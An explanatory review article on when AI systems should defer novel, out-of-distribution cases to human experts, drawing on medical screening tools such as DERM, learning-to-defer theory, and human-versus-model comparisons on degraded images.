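# Do human experts outperform AI models on novel inputs by enough to justify deferring to them?

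## When an AI system hands a novel case to a person, and what this assumes

Deferral means that an AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Suppose a clinic uses a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and suspicious, and a patient sends in a blurred picture of a mole. The program learned from sharp pictures, so it gives no diagnosis and sends the case to a dermatologist. Medical screening services and social media platforms already use versions of this arrangement, in which software handles most cases and people handle the rest.

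Many studies show that models tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. Handing such inputs to a person is a good idea only if the person makes enough fewer mistakes on them than the model to be worth the person's time. Much less research has examined whether this is the case.

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a program that some NHS hospitals use to sort urgent skin cancer referrals, is an example of this arrangement. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent queue; otherwise a dermatologist looks at the pictures. People assess lesions that DERM cannot, including those covered by hair or on the palms, soles or nails. In its *Committee discussion*, NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new technology, cites the company's figure that DERM cannot assess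 about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway.

### Kinds of novel input

An input is novel, or out-of-distribution, when it is unlike the model's training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists several causes: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, people tamper with inputs to mislead a model, and conditions change after the data is collected. The paper distinguishes novelty from ambiguity, where the model has seen plenty of similar cases and still cannot tell the classes apart. A sharp photograph of a mole is ambiguous rather than novel if it resembles a thousand others in the training data, half of them malignant.

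The blurred mole is a corruption, meaning a familiar input degraded by, for example, blur, noise or low contrast. Some products have a separate output for such images. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) describes VISUHEALTH-AI DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns one of three results: disease that needs referral, no disease that needs referral, or "ungradable image", with advice to refer the patient to hospital. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes another system, IDx-DR, which prompts the operator to retake a bad picture.

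Domain shift occurs when a model does the same task in a new setting, such as another hospital, camera or population. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) used labelled skin photographs from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Using their classifier at a clinic in Glasgow, with different cameras and patients, would be a domain shift even if the diseases were identical.

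Their data also contain many rare cases, meaning kinds of case with few examples in the training data. The 26 most common skin conditions, with at least 100 cases each, account for about four fifths of the patients. The other 199 conditions are each rare, and some appear only once, but together they account for about one patient in five.

An unseen class is a category with no training examples, and the model may have no label for it. Roy and colleagues created unseen classes deliberately by dividing the 199 rare conditions so that none in the test set had appeared in training. Unseen classes also arise in DERM's ordinary use. NICE's *The technologies* lists DERM's seven possible labels: melanoma, five other named types and "benign". A rare cancer outside that list can only be given one of those seven labels.

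### How a system picks the cases to hand over

A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an input is and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (2022) describes this general method, and most research focuses on how to compute the score. The simplest version uses the classifier's own output and flags an input if no condition gets a high probability, but neural networks often give confident wrong answers on novel inputs. Another approach fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's internal activations for each class of training image, then measures how far a new image falls from all of them. Roy and colleagues had some rare conditions to train on, so they gave each one a separate label that means "abstain" and trained the network to separate common conditions from rare ones at the same time.

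None of these scores contains any information about the person who will receive the case. (Detectors also miss novel inputs and flag familiar ones, which adds to the bill.)

Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between the model's answer and a person's. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early source of the term, contrasts this with rejection learning, in which a model declines to answer without adapting to the strengths and weaknesses of whoever takes over. Mozannar and Sontag give the standard mathematical treatment in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their system has a classifier, which predicts, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Both learn from past cases that include the correct answer and the expert's answer.

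For a case x, let m(x) be the probability that the model's best answer is right and h(x) the probability that the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the rule with the fewest expected mistakes defers exactly when h(x) is at least as large as m(x). Rejection learning instead sets a fixed penalty c for deferring, and the system answers whenever its confidence is at least 1 − c, regardless of h(x).

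Novelty-triggered deferral also leaves out h(x). The system defers when an input appears unlike its training data, without estimating how well the person would do on it.

### A human-AI team with a novelty detector

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) combines both methods in one design. It is meant for decisions such as what price to offer a customer or whether to remove a post, where the records show only the outcome of the action actually taken. The learning-to-defer part of the design has an algorithm that picks actions and a router that assigns each case to the algorithm or to a person. Every decision earns a reward between 0 and 1, and when a person decides, the system subtracts a cost C(x) for that person's time and expertise. Training adjusts the router to maximize the total reward after subtracting these costs.

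When the data may shift after launch, they place a novelty detector in front of the router. The detector compares each incoming case with the training data and sends every case it flags directly to the human, bypassing the router.

There is good reason to bypass the router. It is itself a model, fitted to the same historical cases, so its estimate of who would do better is least reliable when the input is unfamiliar. On a novel case there may be no record from which to estimate h(x) or m(x). But bypassing the router still leaves the system without a good estimate, so the design relies on a general belief about people. Gao and colleagues state this belief cautiously, writing that humans "might generalize better", and support it with earlier research on children recognising pictures and on people pricing unusual orders.

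Gao and colleagues also allow that the algorithm "may still outperform its human counterpart in some OOD cases" (OOD is short for out-of-distribution). Once some outcomes have come in after launch, the operator can therefore move the detector's boundary to wherever the total reward is highest. This is a sensible fix, but it needs results on shifted cases, and there are none on the first day. All of this comes from the February 2023 version of the paper. The abstract of the November 2025 revision no longer mentions distribution shift.

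### The condition for deferral to pay

Human advantage is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same inputs, so it can be negative. Deferral is worthwhile when the human advantage on the deferred cases exceeds the burden of asking, with both measured in the same units.

The condition follows from the setup of Mozannar and Sontag, who allow for a cost c(x) on top of the expert's errors. Count each mistake as 1. If the model answers, the expected loss is 1 − m(x). If the person answers, it is 1 − h(x) + c(x). The second figure is the smaller one when

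h(x) − m(x) > c(x).

For a batch of cases, averages over the deferred cases replace the single values. Averages over all cases are unsuitable because a person who is worse than the model overall may be better on the deferred cases, or the reverse.

Here c(x) is the cost of a consultation, measured in mistakes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets it at 0.05 in one experiment, so twenty consultations count as much as one error. In practice, costs are measured in pounds and minutes. An assessment by DERM costs £30, and NICE gives the price of human review as a further £8.20 if NHS staff do it or £17 if the company's dermatologist does. To compare £8.20 with a percentage point of accuracy, somebody has to put a price on a wrong answer. At £164 per mistake, for instance, the £8.20 review costs 0.05 of a mistake. A single price is a simplification, because a missed melanoma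 is far worse than a £164 mistake and a needless appointment may cost less.

### Accuracy drop is not human advantage

Accuracy drop is accuracy on familiar inputs minus accuracy on novel ones, for one decision-maker. It is easy to confuse with human advantage, and the two can point in opposite directions. Take an invented model and two invented people:

| | Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | Accuracy drop | Human advantage on novel inputs |
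|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 25 points | – |
| Person A | 85% | 75% | 10 points | +5 points |
| Person B | 85% | 68% | 17 points | −2 points |

Passing the novel cases to person A gains 5 correct decisions in every 100, before subtracting the cost of asking. Passing them to person B loses 2 in every 100, so it would be a mistake even if B worked for free. B's accuracy fell less on novel cases than the model's did, by 17 points compared with 25, but the model started so far ahead that it is still more accurate than B.

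The human advantage on novel inputs equals the human advantage on familiar inputs plus the model's drop in accuracy minus the person's. For A that is −10 + (25 − 10) = 5, and for B it is −10 + (25 − 17) = −2. A person who starts well ahead of the model can also lose more accuracy than the model does and still be worth asking. Choosing who should decide therefore requires knowing both accuracies on the novel cases, and evidence that models are brittle, or even that people are less brittle, is not enough.

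Writing on the subject often treats a model's drop in performance on novel inputs as reason enough to defer to a person. In a 2026 thesis summary, Montreuil notes that AI systems often fail on out-of-distribution inputs and presents learning to defer as the way to address this. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, reports an earlier suggestion that a person and an AI together are more likely to beat either alone on such inputs "because of AI's performance drop". That may well be true in a given case, but it doesn't follow from the drop. Tailor, Patra and colleagues state their premise more openly in a footnote to *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), where they assume that every human involved "can possibly outperform the predictive model".

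Simulations can assume from the start that people handle novel inputs better than the model does. In one test, Gao and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and tried it on digits from street photographs, then did the same in reverse. They gave their simulated people the same accuracy on both sets because digits are simple, which seems reasonable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* adds noise to the model's pictures "to make expert consultation meaningful", but draws the experts' answers from labels that people had given to the clean originals, so nobody in that experiment tried to read a noisy picture. Such tests can show whether a routing method uses a human advantage where one exists, but they are not evidence that real people would have that advantage.

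In practice, cases are sometimes referred to a person as a precaution, without a comparison of how well the person and the AI handle them. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of eye screening, advises referring patients whose images the software flags as poor. It acknowledges in the same passage that a larger set of such images would be needed to find out whether the AI or a clinician reads them better.

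### Novel to the model, and perhaps not to the person

What counts as novel depends on a particular model's training data, though some vision researchers grade novelty by human difficulty instead. A person may have seen inputs that are new to the model. Palms and soles are outside DERM's remit, but dermatologists have examined plenty of them. A specialist may see a condition every year that has only one photograph in Google's dataset. In cases like these, the detector flags an input that is unfamiliar to the model but familiar to the person, so deferral has a good chance of helping.

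NICE's *Recommendations* ask for a healthcare professional's review when DERM, an AI program that assesses skin lesions, is used on people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence on it comes from white skin. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that when DERM would have discharged a patient with one of the two darkest skin types on the standard scale, the software sends the case to a clinician instead. This affects roughly 2–4% of patients. The company adds that it knows of no evidence that DERM does worse on these patients, and NICE records that it also told the committee that clinicians are themselves less accurate on skin lesions in Black and Asian patients. The company has an interest in that argument, but if it is right, the group with the least evidence on DERM is also one that clinicians find hard, and they could be more or less accurate than DERM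 there. The rule may still be defensible as a second check against missed cancers, since it applies only to patients whom DERM would discharge, but that is a different justification from clinicians being more accurate.

Some cases are also new to the person but routine for the model, such as a tropical skin disease that is common in the training set but that a doctor in a temperate country has never seen. A novelty detector is not designed to flag these cases.

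A person may also have side information, meaning facts that the model lacks, such as the patient's history or the results of a physical examination. Mozannar and Sontag give this as a reason an expert could be worth asking even when the model has ample data. Side information can help as much on familiar inputs as on novel ones, so a novelty detector is a poor guide to when it matters. Whether the person has it also depends on how the case is handed over. A dermatologist with the patient in the room can ignore a blurred photograph and look at the mole, but one who receives the same photograph through a remote service has little more information than the program had, and may do best to ask for another picture.

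The h(x) in the condition therefore depends on who the person is, what information they have, and when they are asked. Tailor and colleagues point out that a system fitted to one radiologist will send the wrong cases to a colleague filling in from another hospital. Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that fatigue alone is enough to change the same expert's reliability over time, although most work on learning to defer treats it as fixed.

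## Three views on who should decide novel cases

Deferring to a person is worthwhile when their advantage over the model on a case outweighs the burden of asking them. On a novel input, though, a system's designer usually has to choose without knowing how accurate either the person or the model will be. Some researchers hold that people are the better fallback, so the system should hand over any input that looks unfamiliar. Others report that a good model can match or beat people even on these inputs. A third group, who work on learning to defer, would estimate both accuracies and compare them, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. These groups overlap, and some of the best objections to a view come from people who hold it.

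### People as the fallback

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a program that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program, a widely used Epic Systems product, had begun to raise false alarms because Covid-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) use this case to argue that safe AI depends on alert clinicians. They say doctors should notice when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgment, and should keep asking whether anything about their practice is unusual or has recently changed.

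The episode is good evidence that people can tell when a program has stopped working, but weaker evidence that they diagnose better than the program in the same conditions, because the letter gives no figures for the doctors' accuracy. A committee looking at a run of false alarms also has an easier job than a doctor deciding whether a single alarm is false. Finlayson and colleagues ask whether clinicians are ready for this task, and their checklist of hazards includes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program's output.

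People may do better on novel cases because their experience is more varied. A dermatologist has worked with several cameras and many kinds of patient, and has spent a lifetime recognising things in bad light. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection* (2022), a primer on cancer screening, holds that practitioners "can subconsciously adapt" to changing conditions, while models need monitoring and regular updates. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of the claim in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* They call weakness on novel inputs "a structural property of data-driven models", not a temporary flaw. They add that this weakness matters all the time because rare diseases, odd presentations and new imaging settings are everyday events in medicine.

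But people do not always adapt smoothly. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes how doctors had trouble adjusting when hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that the heart releases when it is damaged. A positive result on the old test almost always meant a heart attack, but the new test can be positive for many other reasons. A model trained on the old results would have had the same trouble. It is also doubtful that models' weakness on novel inputs is structural. Obuchowicz and colleagues report that models pretrained on large unlabelled collections of images carry over better from one scanner or hospital to another, and that foundation models, which train on very broad data, may be more robust still. If broader data reduces the weakness, then both the weakness and a doctor's advantage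 from having seen more are matters of degree.

People may also understand causes where a model has only correlations. Somebody who knows why fever usually accompanies infection can work out what to expect when a new virus is giving everyone a fever. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's example, a formula based on a man's habits predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg can tell that he won't. Obuchowicz and colleagues argue that this ability comes from the body, because people combine sight, touch and balance into a causal model of the physical world that current AI systems lack. That is a good argument about surgery, but it is less relevant to reading a noisy scan, where the difficulty is seeing what is there. A causal explanation also helps only if it is right, which is hardest to ensure when a disease is new.

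Side information is easier to identify. A doctor can feel how stiff a tissue is, smell an odour and watch a patient walk. Radiologists also read an image alongside the patient's age, history and other illnesses, and Obuchowicz and colleagues point out that an image model has none of this unless somebody supplies it. Age and history are already in the medical record, so somebody often can. Researchers have built systems that combine images with records, but the review finds that these still generalise poorly to rare cases. Models still cannot touch or smell a patient, and neither can doctors who work remotely.

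### Knowing when to stop and ask

Perhaps the most appealing argument for letting people decide novel cases is that they know when a case is beyond their competence. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, call asking a colleague about an unusual case "a natural reflex for human physicians". In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study, trainee family doctors in Germany said that when very unsure, they still preferred talking to an experienced colleague to consulting a language model. Their trust in colleagues does not show who would have been right. Obuchowicz and colleagues contrast people with AI, which tends to produce an answer even when the assumptions behind it have failed.

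Kompa and colleagues argue that a medical model should be able to return "I don't know", so that a doctor can take a second look or order more tests. They observe that many measures of a model's uncertainty work much like a novelty detector, by measuring how far an input is from the training data. In their example, a model that locates organs in MRI scans should report high uncertainty if the patient has situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are mirrored. Two 2026 reviews of skin imaging give similar advice. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends that systems suggest an expert opinion when they are uncertain, and lists uncommon lesions and new devices among the dangers. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that a system unable to recognise an unfamiliar input may answer confidently "when deferral would be safer".

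This proposal weakens the argument that inspired it. If engineers can build a model that returns "I don't know" at the right moments, people are no longer the only ones who can notice unusual cases. They have to be better at deciding those cases, and Kompa and colleagues offer no evidence on that. One of the formulas they present uses the fixed penalty of rejection learning, so a single number represents everything that happens after the model abstains, including any mistake the doctor makes, and it is the same for a professor of radiology as for a tired junior. They also remark that a patient with a unique presentation makes a physician uncertain too. A radiologist will recognise mirrored organs at a glance, but other patients would puzzle both the radiologist and the model.

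The point about more tests still holds. A doctor who receives a strange case can take a biopsy or ask the patient to come back in a month, rather than having to choose from the model's list of labels. This is a benefit of deferral even when the doctor would do no better than the model on the original picture. Machines can provide some of this benefit too. The eye-screening system that prompts its operator to retake a bad photograph gets more information without consulting a doctor.

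Two other arguments for letting people decide do not depend on their being more accurate. Obuchowicz and colleagues argue that a system that cannot bear responsibility cannot replace a professional whose job includes bearing it. That is a reason for a doctor to sign off on the decision even if the doctor is slightly less accurate than the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 preprint on overseeing AI systems, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues argue that judging whether a model behaves as people intend requires people, especially in novel situations. Unlike whether a mole is malignant, the correct answer to that question depends partly on what people want.

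### The model as the better choice

The opposing view questions the evidence that humans do better on novel inputs. Vision researchers used to train models on ImageNet, a curated collection of photographs, and then test them on pictures with added blur or noise. People did better than the models on these pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that such tests no longer measure how models handle novel inputs. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or badly compressed.

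Newer models may do well on existing tests of novel images only because their training data included similar distortions. Li and colleagues raise this possibility and built LAION-C to check it. The test consists of six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Li and colleagues report a "paradigm shift" from people outperforming models on novel images to the best models matching or beating the best human observers. If that holds generally, the human advantage was largely a product of small training sets, and a system that refers every unusual image to a person will often get a less accurate answer than the model would have given.

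This finding may not carry over to deferral. Li and colleagues deliberately included images that are hard for people, because earlier tests had used only the kinds of images on which people excel. They also made the strongest level of each distortion severe enough to reduce either people or a standard vision model to guessing. This seems a fair correction, but it makes the result depend partly on which distortions the researchers pick. Their conclusion is also about the best models, and they found large differences between models, so it may not hold for the model a particular clinic has bought.

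Scale has not reached every field equally, either. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, using most of a set of about 101,000 retinal photographs. None of the networks was accurate enough to be worth studying further when tested on pictures from a camera that had supplied none of the training images. The result shows that 100,000 pictures in one specialty are no substitute for scale, but it doesn't refute the argument from scale, because the networks were of an older, fairly small design. The comparison included no doctors, so it also doesn't show whether deferral would have helped.

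Another argument for the model is that people also get worse on difficult inputs. A blur that hides the edge of a mole from a classifier also hides it from a dermatologist. To illustrate the limits of eyesight, Obuchowicz and colleagues added faint horizontal stripes to an X-ray image of a bone, imitating fractures. The stripes were visible in the bright and dark parts of the bone but barely visible in the middle, where a simple mathematical filter of the kind used inside vision networks still detected them. They conclude that networks can outperform the eye under controlled conditions but remain unreliable outside them. The example supports the claim that people have blind spots, but it doesn't settle whether people or models lose more accuracy on novel images.

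Finally, a model that starts well ahead can lose more accuracy than a person and still lead, as in the earlier invented example of person B. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model led by about 19 percentage points overall. On the questions where it was least confident, it still answered 37.7% correctly, compared with 28.4% for people.

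Low confidence is not the same as novelty, and the participants weren't specialists, although some of the questions came from tests written to challenge specialists. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence against deferring to whoever happens to be available than against deferring to an expert. The argument also depends on there being a head start, and in breast screening, according to Obuchowicz and colleagues, the better programs perform about as well as expert radiologists. When the two are equally accurate on familiar images, even a small difference in how much their accuracy drops on novel ones determines which should read the scan.

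### Comparing the two case by case

Supporters of learning to defer think it is a mistake to treat all novel inputs alike. A dermatologist might be far better than the model on a rare rash and slightly worse on a blurred mole, but a novelty detector would send both to the dermatologist. Mozannar and Sontag, whose rule compares the expert's chance of being right with the model's, also argue for training the model together with the component that routes cases. They imagine two groups of patients, an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly, and a simple model that can separate the sick from the healthy only with a straight line. A model trained without reference to the expert fits one line to both groups and does badly on both. A model trained with the routing component can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly.

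Their method takes an ordinary classifier, which gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and adds one more output, "defer". The penalty for one training example is

−log p(correct diagnosis) − log p(defer),

where the second term counts only if the expert was right. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. When the expert was wrong, the model can reduce the penalty only by putting more probability on the correct diagnosis. When the expert was right, it can also do so by putting more on "defer". Over many examples, "defer" comes to score highly on the kinds of case that the expert usually gets right.

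With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs settle at definite values. Let h be the probability that the expert is right about a case, and let q be the probability that a particular diagnosis is correct. That diagnosis then gets the output q/(1 + h), and "defer" gets h/(1 + h). Because both are divided by the same number, "defer" comes out on top exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best single diagnosis. Suppose a lesion has a 60% chance of being benign and a 40% chance of being melanoma:

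| Expert's chance of being right | Output for "benign" | Output for "melanoma" | Output for "defer" | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | Expert |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Model |

Mozannar and Sontag also let the designer give less weight to examples the expert gets right, so that the model uses more of its capacity on the ones the expert gets wrong.

All of this requires the expert's answers, and the proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will later face. Mozannar and Sontag consider it reasonable to expect samples of an expert's decisions. That is true for routine cases, because a hospital has thousands of past readings by its own radiologists. It has few or none for novel cases, which is why Gao and colleagues bypass their router. The "defer" output will still produce a number for a patient with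 a new disease, but training hasn't linked that number to how well the doctor would do.

Wundram and Baumgartner tested whether learned deferral breaks down in this way. They added blur and noise to retinal photographs and compared two learned methods with five that defer when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. A good method should defer the cases the model would get wrong, so the model's accuracy on the remaining photographs should rise as it defers more. On noisy photographs, one learned method did the reverse and kept deferring images the model would have classified correctly. With the other, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the system defer less. Several of the uncertainty-based methods did better, but another did poorly throughout.

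This is a warning about learned deferral on novel inputs, but it is not quite a test of Mozannar and Sontag's idea. The training formulas that Wundram and Baumgartner give include a fixed penalty for deferring but no record of any expert's answers, so the systems could learn which cases the model handled poorly but not which ones a doctor would handle well.

Even on ordinary questions, the comparison is hard to make. Xu and colleagues found that the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Sending exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. Routing by confidence reached only 69.3%, mainly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. They conclude that performance is limited less by how accurate people are than by whether decisions reach them when it matters. This supports the premise of learning to defer, that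 the problem is choosing which cases to hand to people, but it gives little reason to think the method can solve that problem.

One reason to begin by deferring novel cases to people, even without believing that they are better at them, is to find out whether they are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) presents a system that learns how accurate people are while it is running, from "delayed, selectively observed human feedback". The feedback is selective because a person's answer is recorded only for cases that reached a person, whereas a model's answer can easily be recorded for every case. If a clinic let the model decide its novel cases, it would learn nothing about its doctors. It could instead send those cases to doctors for a while, keep the model's unused guesses, and compare the two sets of answers once biopsies or follow-up visits have shown which were right. If the doctors turn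 out not to be better, the clinic can stop deferring.

Novel cases arrive slowly and differ from one another, so an expert's answers on fifty blurred photographs reveal little about how well the expert would judge images from a new camera. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* lists several ways to manage with fewer expert answers, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 method for data in which some expert answers are missing. Missing answers are easiest to fill in when the expert has answered many similar cases, which a novel input lacks. The expert's reliability may also have changed by the time enough answers are in. Mou and Wynn address this problem by giving the system a record of the expert's recent successes and failures.

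### The facts in dispute

Until somebody has those answers for the clinic in question, the choice has to rest on what studies of other people and other models have found. The disagreement then comes down to four questions:

- What kind of novelty is it? Larger training sets can take in more blurred pictures and more cameras, so the case for the model is strongest for corruptions and domain shifts. They help less with a disease that hardly anyone has photographed.
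- How large is the human advantage, and is it positive? The people measured have to be the ones who would receive the cases. Students recruited for an experiment can't stand in for dermatologists.
- Where does the advantage come from? If it comes from having seen more kinds of picture, larger models may erase it. An advantage that comes from examining the patient should last longer, though it may help on familiar cases too.
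- Does it survive deferral? A radiologist who reads every scan in a hospital works in different conditions from one who receives only the strange ones, perhaps in a hurry and with the model's guess attached. An advantage measured in the first setting could shrink or disappear in the second.

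## People and vision models on degraded images and new photographs

Vision researchers have run some of the most tightly controlled comparisons of people and models on novel inputs. People and models classify the same pictures from the same list of answers, so the difference between their scores directly measures the human advantage. Most of the pictures are corrupted photographs of everyday objects. People were clearly ahead in 2018. Since then, whether people do better has come to depend on the model, the type and strength of the corruption, and how long people see the picture.

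### How the laboratory test works

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used a method that several later studies copied. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Few people know that many breeds, so the researchers grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and knife. They then degraded the photographs in twelve ways, most of them in graded steps. Contrast, for example, had eight levels, from 100% down to 1%.

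In each trial, a picture appears in the middle of a screen for 200 milliseconds, and a patch of visual noise immediately replaces it. The volunteer then has to click one of the 16 everyday categories. There is no "don't know" button, so a volunteer who sees nothing useful has to guess, and will be right 6.25% of the time on average. The network gets the same picture and gives a probability to each of ImageNet's fine categories. The researchers add up the probabilities within each everyday category and take the category with the largest total as the network's answer.

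The networks in these tests processed each picture once, from input to answer, but the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. The short view and the patch of noise, which psychologists call a mask, limit that feedback. This makes the comparison of quick recognition fair, but it gives people less time than they would normally have to decide a real case.

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human trials and tested three well-known networks. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with swapped colours. People did better on all the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. One of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image "bottle" when the noise was strong.

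The researchers then trained new networks on the distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a large margin but often did no better on the others. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much the same to a person, but a network trained on either was close to guessing on the other. Even networks trained on eight distortions at once got only 11–14% right on a kind of noise they had not seen, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

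These results are probably the best laboratory support for deferring to a person when an input is novel. Many of the distortions were new to the people too, and they still handled them well. Engineers can't train a model on every distortion that might turn up, so on this evidence a person was a good fallback for the ones they hadn't planned for.

### Larger training sets and the lead that people kept

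*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, using 85,120 human trials. By then, the best models had overtaken people in accuracy on 12 of the 17 sets.

The size of the training set made the biggest difference. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on about a million photographs, averaged 55.9% across the sets. A large network of a newer design, trained on 14 million, averaged 73.3%, which was better than people. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, reached 82.9%. The researchers wondered whether a new gap was opening, with machines outperforming people.

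People were still ahead on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that give one object the surface texture of another. In all five, an object's outline is more useful than its surface for identifying it, and the same study found that people rely on outlines more than the networks do. Blur matters most for deferral because cameras often produce it, whereas a dermatologist, for example, would not be asked to judge a mole from its silhouette.

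The averages leave out levels of distortion at which people scored below 20%. The researchers excluded them because they also wanted to compare people's mistakes with the models', and random guesses contain no pattern to compare. The averages therefore provide little evidence about the most distorted pictures, which a novelty detector is especially likely to flag.

Geirhos and colleagues also note that huge training collections probably included more greyscale and low-contrast images. This hardly matters to a clinic deciding what to do with low-contrast pictures, because if a model reads them well, the clinic can use it without extra help, however the model learned to do so. It matters more for a distortion that nobody has seen before, where the 2018 failures are still a reason for caution.

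### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

A blur setting of 10 and a noise setting of 0.35 are on different scales, so it is hard to tell which degrades a picture more. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) puts distortions on one scale by measuring how much each lowers people's accuracy. It uses the human trials from the 2021 study and covers 14 of that study's 17 types of distortion.

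They first convert each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where raw accuracies bunch together. The score for a distortion is then

(mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

On undistorted pictures, people's logits averaged 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers people's accuracy to 50%, their logit is 0 and the score is (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. Dividing by the standard deviation shows how large the drop is compared with the normal variation in people's logits on undistorted pictures.

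The researchers fitted a statistical model to the scores, and it sorted the distortions into four groups, which they call regimes:

| Regime | People's accuracy | People compared with models |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Models usually ahead |
| Near | Moderately lower | Models broadly follow people, with differences between distortions |
| Far | Much lower, at a rate that depends on the distortion | People often ahead on blur |
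| Extreme | No better than guessing | Left out of the comparison |

People again did better than the models on blur, but only when it was strong. Older networks did particularly badly on strong blur. The ranking of people and models changed little between the near and far regimes for low contrast and for a filter that keeps only fine detail. People's accuracy varied less across distortions than the models' did. That consistency has some value in a fallback, even when a particular model would score higher on a given distortion.

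Deferring to a person whenever an input is novel works poorly for the most heavily degraded pictures. They are very unlike clean training photographs, so a good novelty detector should flag them, but the person who receives them can only guess. Asking for another picture would be more useful, but the detector's score doesn't show whether a person could read the one it flagged.

People also differed more in which pictures they got right as the distortions became stronger. Most people failed on the same difficult pictures when the distortions were mild. One person's results on badly degraded pictures are therefore a weaker guide to how a colleague would do.

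The 31 models in this analysis are weak by 2026 standards. Most of the pure vision models were trained on ImageNet's ordinary training set, and the vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, were older ones such as CLIP and BLIP. The results therefore show that people can recognize strongly blurred pictures better than those models, but they don't show that people can do it better than a current model.

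### The whole range from clear to unreadable

Most tests use a few preset strengths of each corruption, and the choice of strengths can affect whether people or models do better. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tried to cover the full range from a perfect picture to a ruined one. They used an existing measure of image quality to estimate how much visual information each corruption had destroyed, on a scale from 0 to 1. ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted photographs, covers 56% of that range for one common type of blur and only 33% for motion blur.

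The researchers recruited 7,718 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them pictures with 14 corruptions. The view was again 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask and a choice of 16 categories. The researchers then drew a curve of accuracy against lost information for people and for each of 21 models. The area under a curve is the average accuracy over the whole range. To see how close a model came to people, they calculated

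1 − (average human lead / average human accuracy),

counting the human lead as zero wherever the model was ahead. A model gets 1 only if it is at least as accurate as people at every strength.

No model matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. Shen and colleagues conclude that people's lead is bigger than Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because six of the 14 corruptions in the later study are kinds of blur, on which people had kept their lead in 2021 too. People's lead in the later study also doesn't come from sketches or silhouettes, and the study includes DINOv2, one of the strongest vision models then available. It is fairly good evidence that people still had an advantage on blur over models of that generation.

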